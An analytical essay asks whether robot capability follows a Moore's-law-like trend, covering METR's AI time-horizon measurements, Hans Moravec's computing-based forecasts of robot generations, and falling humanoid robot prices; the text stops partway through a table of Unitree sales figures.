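# Is there a Moore's law for robots? Trends in robot capability and the approach to human equivalence

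## What a Moore's law for robots would mean

A Moore's law for robots would be a regular doubling in what robots can do, steady enough to predict when they will match people at physical work. The original Moore's law describes computer chips, whose transistor count has doubled about every two years for half a century. Robots already weld car bodies and move goods around warehouses, but they do little of the manual work in homes, on building sites or in hospitals, and forecasters disagree about whether that gap will close in a few years or several decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his schedule of robot generations on the growth of computing power. Other forecasters extrapolate from trends in prices, reliability or test scores.

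In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected this to continue. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to about two years. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says Moore's law has held for more than 50 years, which is right for the two-year rate. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors and Apple's M1 Max, from 2021, had 57 billion, which is one doubling about every two years.

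Moore's law held for so long partly because engineers had one undisputed measure of progress, the number of transistors on a chip. They could also achieve each doubling the same way as the last, by shrinking the transistors. If a transistor shrinks to about 70% of its former length and width, it takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the same chip. The law was also in part a target that many companies worked to hit. Chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps of what each generation would require, so a firm that made lenses or chemicals knew years ahead what its customers would want.

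Robots have no counterpart to the transistor. Motors, gearboxes and batteries do not get better simply by shrinking, and an arm that lifts a 20-kilogram box has to stay roughly the same size. Even in chips, more transistors stopped bringing all the same benefits in the mid-2000s, when clock speeds stopped climbing quickly while transistor counts kept doubling.

Wright's law may suit robot hardware better than Moore's law, because it ties progress to production instead of time. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported in 1936 that the cost of an aircraft fell by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubled. The Nth unit costs c × N^(−b), where c is the cost of the first unit, so each doubling of N cuts the cost by a share of 1 − 2^(−b). With b at 0.32, the cut is 20%. If cumulative output doubles every year, the cost halves about every three years, and a chart of cost against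 time would look the same as one produced by Moore's law. If orders fall and cumulative output takes four years to double, the cost takes about twelve years to halve, so forecasting robot prices requires forecasting robot sales.

### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth follows C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/d), where C0 is the starting level, t is the time since the start and d is the doubling time. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ C(t) = log₂ C0 + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. This is why charts of technical progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each doubling takes up the same height.

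People who call a technology "exponential" often confuse three patterns of growth. In steady exponential growth, the doubling time d stays constant and the line on a logarithmic chart is straight. In accelerating growth, d gets shorter and the line bends upward. An S-curve looks almost exactly like steady exponential growth at first, then flattens as it nears a ceiling.

Suppose testers count the household chores that each year's best robot can do unaided, and over five years they get 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The table compares three curves that could fit those counts. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 1.1 years and each later doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. The S-curve levels off at 200 chores.

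| Year | Steady doubling | Shrinking doubling time | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 3,600 | 172 |

Through year 4, every curve passes within 10% of the five readings. Differences that small would be hard to see on a logarithmic chart, and measurement error could easily hide them. By year 10, the highest and lowest curves differ by a factor of 21. The accelerating curve's doubling intervals add up to only 22 years, so it reaches infinity in year 22, and the pattern must break before then.

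### What robots would need

A Moore's law for robots needs a unit of measurement, a fixed set of tasks, successive generations of robots that testers can compare fairly, and a known level of human performance.

The unit is probably the hardest to supply. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that nobody can tell whether AI is improving exponentially without an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Test scores mostly just rank systems. Measuring doubling also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Dollars and metres per second meet both requirements, so a robot's price and running speed are easy to chart. Dexterity, which matters more to an employer, has no such unit.

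A fixed task set makes it possible to track progress over time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models soon ace each new benchmark and researchers introduce a harder one, but scores on the two can't be compared, so they can't show a long-term trend. Videos of a company's robot folding towels one year and loading a dishwasher the next have the same problem.

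To compare generations of robots, testers have to give the old machine and the new one the same tasks under the same conditions. "Generation" can refer to a robot's body, its onboard computer or the model that controls it, and a company may change all of them at once. It may also change how much help the robot gets, for instance from a person steering it remotely (teleoperation). To establish the human level, testers have to time people on the same tasks and state which people they timed, because a professional mover and an ordinary householder set quite different standards for carrying a sofa downstairs.

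### The parts of human equivalence

To match a competent worker, a robot must match the worker's range of tasks, success rate, speed, cost and hours of work between failures. Welding robots have long been faster and more consistent than people at the one weld they are set up to make, but they can do almost nothing else.

The success rate causes the most confusion, because a robot with a nearly perfect rate can still be far from usable. A robot that sorts one parcel a minute, as fast as a person, and gets 99% of them right fails about once every 100 minutes, or nearly five times in an eight-hour shift. To average one failure per 160-hour work month, it would need a success rate of about 99.99%. That is less than one percentage point higher, but it makes the mean time between failures almost 100 times longer. Errors also compound over long chores. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the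 time will finish a 20-step chore only 36% of the time if any slip ruins the job.

### METR's time horizon

The nearest analogue for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

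The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a second or so and the longest took 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies much faster. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.

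Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

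Plotting h against release dates gave the well-known trend, a doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% interval 166 to 240 days). The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Horizons at 80% success doubled at almost the same pace but were four to six times shorter. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. At that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would still fail one in eight 12-minute tasks and would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. The 99% figure extrapolates well beyond the evidence, since Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

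In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling times, in days, depend on where the fit starts and on which tasks go in:

| Models released since | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(The figure for 2019 in the new column uses old estimates for models from before 2023.) The doubling times in both columns get shorter as the starting date moves later, as they would if progress were accelerating. But the new tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2024 by 20 days. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of coding problems, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of around 70 days. One claimed doubling time for language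 models that control robots is shorter still, at 54 days.

The more immediate problem is measuring models at the top of the scale. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored about 12 hours in February 2026, the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show its upper limit. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could say whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

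*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives second-hand figures from The Information: a horizon of about a working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) recounts that in January she thought the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and guessed 24 because the pace might have picked up. A working week is about 40 hours, so growth has probably been faster than the seven-month trend. But 3.6 months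 is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days of January, so there is no sign that the doubling time has kept falling.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test for one bias that could also make the doubling time wrong, which would arise if more skilled people were timed on the harder tasks.

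Another weakness is the use of task length as the unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Models crossed much of that easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up. METR fits an exponential because it matches the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It does not use an S-curve because the data show no slowdown yet, so tiny changes in the early points would produce very different ceilings.

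In early November, METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check it.

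AI agents do worse on real work than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates their success rates on the company's own research tasks. From March to October, these rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we put those rates into METR's formula, using the geometric mean of each band's endpoints as the task length, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough, because each curve rests on two points and the 80% values lie outside the data, but it shows that the growth rate can depend heavily on the success rate required. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is more worrying for robots, which need very high success rates.

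Naam makes a broader case from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks, after adjusting for faulty ones, and says extrapolations of METR's chart are 33 times higher. Part of that gap reflects whose working time is measured. On a small set of METR's own coding problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and METR's task lengths resemble the contractors' times. Allowing for this would shrink Naam's gap to between twofold and sevenfold, which is still large.

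The horizon also leaves out most other parts of human equivalence. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR, so speed has passed the human level while reliability lags. The measure also excludes cost, though the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day by October, at list prices. Judgement trails coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported.

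METR has extended the method to other fields, including self-driving, and found similar exponential trends at very different absolute levels. Extending it to household or factory robots would be harder. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the software tasks are unrealistic, and physical work rarely shares several of the features he lists: a computer can score every task automatically, no other agents interfere, and few tasks have penalties for mistakes. A program that fails can start again from a clean copy, but a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage. Software tests are also quicker to repeat. METR now makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model, which in theory takes a day. Repeating an hour-long chore as many times would take a robotics laboratory 1,000 robot-hours, and someone would have to reset the kitchen after each run.

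## Moravec's forecast from lizard to human

Hans Moravec made the best-known attempt to forecast the progress of robots from Moore's law. He estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, then used the falling price of computers to work out when that much would become affordable. He expected robots to reach the levels of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey along the way. He knew how far they had to go from working on the Stanford Cart as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s. The Cart, a robot the size of a card table with a television camera, took five hours to get through 30 metres of obstacles.

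Moravec (2004) recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his first estimates assumed a crash programme. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and put the brain at about one trillion operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. In 1974 he reckoned that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by wiring together a million microprocessors, for a few billion dollars, but nobody offered the money. By the mid-1980s he was waiting for ordinary computers to become powerful enough, so his forecast came to depend on how much computing power it takes to match a brain and how fast computing gets cheaper.

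### From the retina to the brain

The retina, at the back of the eye, contains a thin layer of circuitry that detects edges and movement. Biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job, so Moravec used it to convert nervous tissue into computing power, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article of 1999, started from the million or so small patches of the image that the retina monitors. It checks each patch about ten times a second, and an efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each check:

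1,000,000 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

He then scaled up by weight, from 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry to a 1,500-gram brain:

1,000 MIPS × (1,500 ÷ 0.02) = 75 million MIPS

He rounded this to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec (1998) had reached the same figure in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* by taking the brain's volume to be about 100,000 times that of the retina.

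Scaling up from the retina is the weakest step. In the 1980s Moravec did it by counting neurons and got 10 million MIPS. He later switched to volume, which gave 100 million, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, and that both options use the same amount of the body's resources, so brains should have evolved to get the most computing out of each cubic centimetre. This is plausible, but he had no second piece of tissue to test it on. The choice of method also matters more than the tenfold revision suggests. Using the neuron counts in his 1998 essay, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, the ratio is 1,000 and the brain would be worth only 1 million MIPS.

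Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist whose comments appeared with the essay, thought the retina was too specialised to represent the rest of the brain, so he counted signals instead. If the cortex has about 100 million columns of neurons with 100 trillion links between them, and each link carries 100 signals a second, then imitating it at one instruction per signal takes 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that it is "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it", so counting signals doesn't measure useful work.

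The lowest and highest of these estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. An error that large would move the forecast date by only about 13 years if computing power doubles every year, or 27 years if it doubles every two years.

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess hardware was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. That is 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction. A fraction of 1/3 would imply a brain of about 10 million MIPS, and 1/3,000 would imply about 10 billion, so chess can't confirm his figure. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (December 2000), Moravec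 called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

### When the computing would arrive

A machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person, so Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. He plotted 150 calculating machines and computers from 1900 to 1997. The computing power a given sum could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. By his account, it doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. His curve therefore bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, and he suspected the doubling time would shrink further.

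His own data table suggests that growth in the 1990s was slower than yearly doubling. The best machine listed for 1990 delivered 3.5 MIPS per $1,000, in 1997 dollars, and the one listed for 1997 delivered 119, a doubling every 16 or 17 months. Continuing at that rate from 1997 would produce the $1,000 brain in 2024, in line with his published forecast of the 2020s, whereas yearly doubling would have produced it in 2017.

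### Four generations of robots

Useful robots would not have to wait for human-scale computing. Moravec expected general-purpose machines, which he called universal robots, to pass through four generations, each with a brain comparable to a more advanced animal's. These are the figures in the Moravec article of 1999:

| Generation | Animal | MIPS | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | Runs programs for almost any simple chore, but copes only with situations the program covers |
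| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Adapts through reward and punishment signals; people can train it |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings; learns by imitation |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | Abstracts, generalises and reasons |

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, compared four generations of robots using the example of a robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef for a Stroganoff. The owner of a first-generation robot has to find it another place to work or ask the manufacturer for a fix. A second-generation robot registers each knock as a kind of pain and gradually learns to chop with its other hand. A third-generation robot practises in a simulation first, where it hits the cabinet many times, and then cooks without hitting the real one. A fourth-generation robot also has a program that reasons about the simulated kitchen.

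Moravec revised the dates several times. The table adds two of his later sources: *Robots*, an undated set of slides that seems to come from the early 2000s, and *Robots, After All* (2003).

| Generation | 1991 paper | 1999 article | Slides | 2003 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (lizard) | 2000–2010 | By 2010 | 2020 | Perhaps by 2020 |
| Second (mouse) | 2010–2020 | Not dated | About 2030 | About 2033 |
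| Third (monkey) | 2020–2030 | Not dated | Not dated | About 2043 |
| Fourth (human) | 2030–2040 | By 2040 | By mid-century | About 2050 |

Moravec's forecast date for the first generation moved 10 to 20 years later between 1991 and 2003, including 10 years between 1999 and 2003. In 1999 he predicted it was 11 years away, and in 2003 he predicted 17. The slides seem to date from the middle of this revision, since their summary still gives "sometime after 2010" for the arrival of universal robots but their timeline gives 2020. Moravec also predicted a less ambitious utility robot that could find its way reliably through unfamiliar places. He called it "less than a decade away" in both 1999 and 2003.

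Moravec also raised his estimates of the computing power required. In 1991 he thought 1,000 MIPS would give a robot roughly the brainpower of a reptile, enough for a first-generation robot that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Research robots had 1,000 MIPS by 2000, at the start of his forecast window. His laboratory used it to build detailed three-dimensional maps of rooms, which was a real advance but far short of cooking. By then he was comparing 1,000 MIPS to a guppy and estimating that a lizard would take 5,000. In 2003 he put the lizard at 10,000 and the human generation at 300 million. The hardware in the 1991 forecast arrived on time without the behaviour he had predicted, and he responded by raising the hardware requirement, which makes his forecasts hard to prove wrong.

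If the retina calculation is right, 5,000 MIPS is enough to imitate a lizard. But the calculation doesn't show how much computing a utility robot needs to do chores such as taking out the rubbish, because lizards don't do them. Better estimates of brain size wouldn't solve this problem. For the utility robot, Moravec relied on what he called commercial and research experience, in other words his own judgement.

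Moravec supported the schedule with a comparison to evolution. In 2003 he noted that animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, while self-contained robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, robots would need about 35 years, until 2038, to match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry. A longer version in his 2000 article matches bits of computer memory to neurons, an alignment he acknowledged was arbitrary. The comparison tracks the size of brains and computers, so it adds little evidence about how quickly engineers can turn larger computers into more skilled robots.

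### The decades at 1 MIPS

To forecast rapid progress in 1998, Moravec had to explain why robots had improved so little since the 1960s. He attributed it to the computers that AI researchers used. Computing became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but these machines stayed at about 1 MIPS because laboratories bought cheaper computers, and more of them, instead of faster ones. In the 1960s and 1970s a laboratory shared a machine that had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. In the early 1980s a research group could buy its own 1-MIPS computer for $100,000, a few years later an individual researcher could have one for $10,000, and by 1990 a basic personal computer provided the same power for $1,000. The power of each machine started to rise only after that, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

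Part of the reason was a belief that 1 MIPS was enough. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought that existing computers could support human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Money was the larger obstacle. Moravec pointed out that a computer driving a vehicle replaces a driver who earns perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

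Robots improved quickly once the freeze ended. In the 1980s they could not reliably cross a room. In October 1995 Navlab V, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle with a 25-MIPS laptop, drove from Washington to San Diego and steered itself more than 95% of the way. Moravec also drew a rough scale of computing power from 30 years of computer vision. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. Picking an object out of clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so doing it at a useful speed required 10,000 MIPS, which would cut the time to under four seconds.

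The economist Robin Hanson raised a good objection in the comments on the essay. He said many AI researchers had avoided the fields where progress had kept pace with computing, such as chess and speech recognition, because they knew processor speed was the limit there. Progress in other fields might depend on how much knowledge a program contained, which a faster processor doesn't supply. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Pressed on whether that knowledge would accumulate as fast as computing power grew, he allowed that other bottlenecks might appear in extreme cases but insisted that computing was "the pacing factor for AI". Robot builders who are short of training data now have the problem Hanson described.

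Hanson also asked whether, on this theory, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's model of this choice, 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations get the hardware for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers who spend the same money on supercomputers get it in year 14. He still preferred the thousand, because he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error. That was a sensible answer, but it implies that progress depends on the number of experiments as well as computer speed, and his schedule does not include the number of experiments.

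### Moravec's paradox

Machines can often easily do things people find hard, such as chess or long division, but have great difficulty with things people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec wrote in his 1991 paper that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". In the early 1970s, reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, while robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, if they managed it at all. By 1991, desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. The best robot for moving the pieces on a normal board was complicated and unreliable.

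Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years animals survived by seeing and moving well, so large parts of the brain do those things very efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. People are bad at it but didn't notice, because they had only each other to compete with until computers arrived. In the 1870s William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after years of work, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times weaker at perception and movement.

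In the 1998 essay, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. The flood had already covered the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memory and had just reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. The highest peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected to be underwater within another 50 years.

Hand-eye coordination is still hard for machines, as he expected. But they have learned social interaction sooner than its height on his map would suggest, at least in writing, where language models now hold fluent conversations on almost any subject. His theory can partly explain this, because language evolved recently. A simpler explanation is that people have written down an enormous amount of conversation for models to learn from, while almost nobody has recorded what fingers feel when they button a shirt.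 If that is right, the order in which machines acquire human skills depends partly on what people happen to have recorded, and robots could master hand-eye coordination sooner than its height on the map implies once someone collects the data.

Either way, the paradox is a reason not to use progress at desk work to predict the timing of progress at manual work. METR's time horizons come almost entirely from desk work.

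### Today's robot computers

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots, reached the market in August 2025. The developer kit was priced at $3,499 (CNX Software, *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000*, 2025). NVIDIA rates the module at up to 2,070 trillion operations per second within 130 watts, about 20 times Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second for the human brain.

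The chip's headline figure and Moravec's figure count different kinds of operations. The headline figure counts operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, and it assumes that the chip can skip half of the arithmetic because half of the numbers are zero. Moravec had in mind instructions such as adding two 10-digit numbers, each of which takes more than 30 bits. Chipmakers also count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Graphics chips reach their rated speed only when they perform thousands of identical calculations side by side, while general-purpose instructions can perform many kinds of operation, including controlling which instruction runs next.

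NVIDIA also publishes speeds for larger numbers and without the skipping. The table compares these speeds with two stricter counts. The first uses the 2,560 general-purpose graphics cores, which run at up to 1.57 GHz according to the NVIDIA datasheet, and assumes each core does one 32-bit multiply-and-add per clock cycle. The second uses the 14 conventional processor cores and assumes each executes 5 to 10 billion instructions per second.

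| What is counted | Trillions per second | Share of Moravec's brain | Nearest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional processor instructions | 0.07–0.14 | About 0.1% | Mouse |
| 32-bit multiply-and-adds | 4 | 4% | Monkey |
| 8-bit operations | 517 | 5 times | Human |
| 4-bit operations | 1,035 | 10 times | Human |
| 4-bit operations, half skipped | 2,070 | 21 times | Human |

The same module matches a mouse, a monkey or several people in computing power, depending on what counts as an instruction. There is some case for using the 8-bit row for vision, because edge detection is largely small sums on 8-bit pixel values, and neural networks tolerate low precision well. For the rest of what a brain does, nobody knows which row is right. Moravec's hardware forecast seems to have been roughly right. He expected a $1,000 machine (about $2,000 in 2025 money) to reach human-scale computing before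 2030, and a $3,499 kit now falls somewhere between his estimates for a monkey and a human.

Moravec was wrong about the acceleration, though. Starting from 119 MIPS per $1,000 in 1997 and adjusting for inflation, computing per dollar has doubled every 16 months if measured by Thor's 8-bit speed, or every two years if measured by its 32-bit speed. Neither rate is faster than that of the 1990s, and both are slower than the yearly doubling he thought he saw. (Desktop graphics cards offer more computing per dollar, but many draw several hundred watts, too much for most battery-powered robots.) Some of the growth also comes from using less precise numbers. NVIDIA advertises 7.5 times the AI computing of Orin, the previous module, but Orin's rating is for 8-bit numbers and Thor's is for less precise ones. With 8-bit numbers on both, the gain is a little under fourfold.

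### Which animal are today's robots?

Robots' behaviour has lagged well behind their hardware. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what autonomous robots could do as of February and found that they deliver food in several cities, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure with high reliability. These abilities match those of Moravec's utility robot, which had 1,000 MIPS and which he compared to a guppy. He was also right that small vacuum cleaners would open the mass market, and Rivière and Denain put today's market for robot cleaners and lawn mowers at $10 billion.

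Moravec expected his first generation of robots, with the intelligence of a lizard, to do almost any simple chore, but no robot can do this yet. Most household tasks remain unreliable or unproven outside the laboratory, although even the most conservative row of the table gives Thor at least 14 times the computing that Moravec said in 1999 a lizard-level robot would need. The first generation is therefore at least 16 years late by his 1999 forecast and 6 years late by his 2003 one. The human-level generation isn't due until 2040 or 2050, so that forecast can't be judged yet.

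Today's robots don't fit Moravec's sequence of generations very well. Some companies train their controllers in huge simulations before using them on a robot, which is the third-generation method. Others use language models to work out what a task requires and where objects belong, which is closer to the fourth. Yet the same robots often fail when they encounter a new object or room, whereas Moravec expected even the first, lizard-level generation to run its programs in homes, streets and fields. He assumed that each generation would build on the abilities of the one before, but engineers have added some abilities from later generations before making those of the first reliable.

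The schedule also left out reliability, though Moravec understood the problem well. He wrote in 1999 that customers sent robots back if they worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, whereas lasting six months "earned the machines a sick day". The best mapping robots of the time could travel office corridors for days before getting lost. To go from a few days to six months, the mean time between failures has to grow perhaps fiftyfold, and we can't predict from a MIPS rating how long that takes.

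### Was computing the bottleneck?

Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist, objected in 1998 that machines need the right structure as well as speed. He pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but achieved little. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while by his estimate AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak. His reply is a strong argument that too little computing rules out success, but it doesn't show that enough computing guarantees it, which nobody could test in 1998.

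Some roboticists working a decade or so later did not feel short of computing. A Foresight Institute writer who visited Willow Garage, a robotics laboratory in California, heard that software was the bottleneck and that nobody there debated whether to hire another person or put a bigger computer on the robot. He also learned of a vision module that took 13 seconds per frame on a standard processor but ran at 60 frames per second on a graphics chip. This made it about 780 times faster, taking it from far slower than human vision to somewhat faster, though it recognised no more objects than before. Both observations can be true, because a robot needs fast vision to catch an object as well as a program that can carry out the catch.

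More recently, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated the computing used to train 26 models that control robot arms and hands. It found that by August 2025 the largest typically used about 1% as much as the largest AI models in other fields. Many of the robot models come from the laboratories that build those larger models, so their developers could have used more computing. Epoch AI thinks they held back because they lacked robot data, and perhaps because of hardware limits. The sample leaves out most robot models, including important ones such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because the researchers could not estimate their training computing, but adding a few of them would not easily close a hundredfold gap.

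The best defence of Moravec is that brain-scale computing is necessary but not sufficient, and that computing used in training counts as well as the robot's onboard computer. Moravec himself expected manufacturers to train robots on factory supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything a robot could carry, then copy the results into every robot sold, which is roughly what companies now do.

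Moravec's estimate that the brain performs 100 trillion operations a second implies about 6 × 10²² operations by the age of 20. The largest robot-specific training effort in Epoch AI's sample, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, used about 10²³. By that count, training the model took more computing than a brain does in 20 years, yet the model can't tie a shoelace as a six-year-old can. Moravec's estimate may be too low, or current methods may learn far less from each operation than a child does. A child also starts with a brain already shaped by evolution, through what Moravec put at up to 10¹⁸ survival experiments. If robot training has to make up for even a small part of that, it could need an enormous amount of computing.

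That defence preserves the idea that computing matters, but it undermines Moravec's dates. He could read the price of a robot's onboard computer off a chart. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much training a robot needs to match a person, so a chart can't show when robots will reach that point.

In 1999 Moravec said he would be proved wrong if some skills still eluded robots after their computers could match a whole brain. On the generous rows of the table, robots' computers have already reached that level, and dexterity is the obvious candidate for such a skill. On the strict rows, robots still have less than a twentieth of the computing he asked for. Better data would help to decide between the two readings. Epoch AI points out that if the shortage of data eased, developers could scale up quickly with computing that already exists. A hundredfold increase is nearly seven doublings,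 or 13 years of progress at the two-year rate, and robot makers could get it without waiting for better chips. Robots would then improve suddenly after a long delay, rather than steadily as Moravec predicted.

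## Humanoid bodies: prices, running speed and durability

Moravec based his schedule on the robot's computer. The body improves at its own pace, and two of its properties, price and running speed, are measured in units that stay the same from year to year. If any part of a robot follows something like Moore's law, the trend should be easiest to see in these two measures. A generation here means a new model of body, and the measures cover only the cost and speed parts of human equivalence.

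### Prices

One of the first humanoids owned by Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, cost around $1 million new in the mid-2000s. The Hindustan Times reported that an equivalent machine from a large Chinese maker such as Unitree or AgiBot now costs around $50,000. A twentyfold fall in 20 years means the price halved about every 4.6 years, or about every four years after adjusting for US inflation.

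Unitree's prices seem to be falling much faster. The company says it shipped more humanoids than any other in 2025. Its stock-market listing prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), gives an average selling price for its humanoids of 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 and 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. That is a halving every 13 months, which looks like strong acceleration compared with the 4.6-year halving time. The table also shows the average cost of making each robot, calculated by dividing Unitree's cost of sales for humanoids by the number sold.

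| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Average cost (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 88% |
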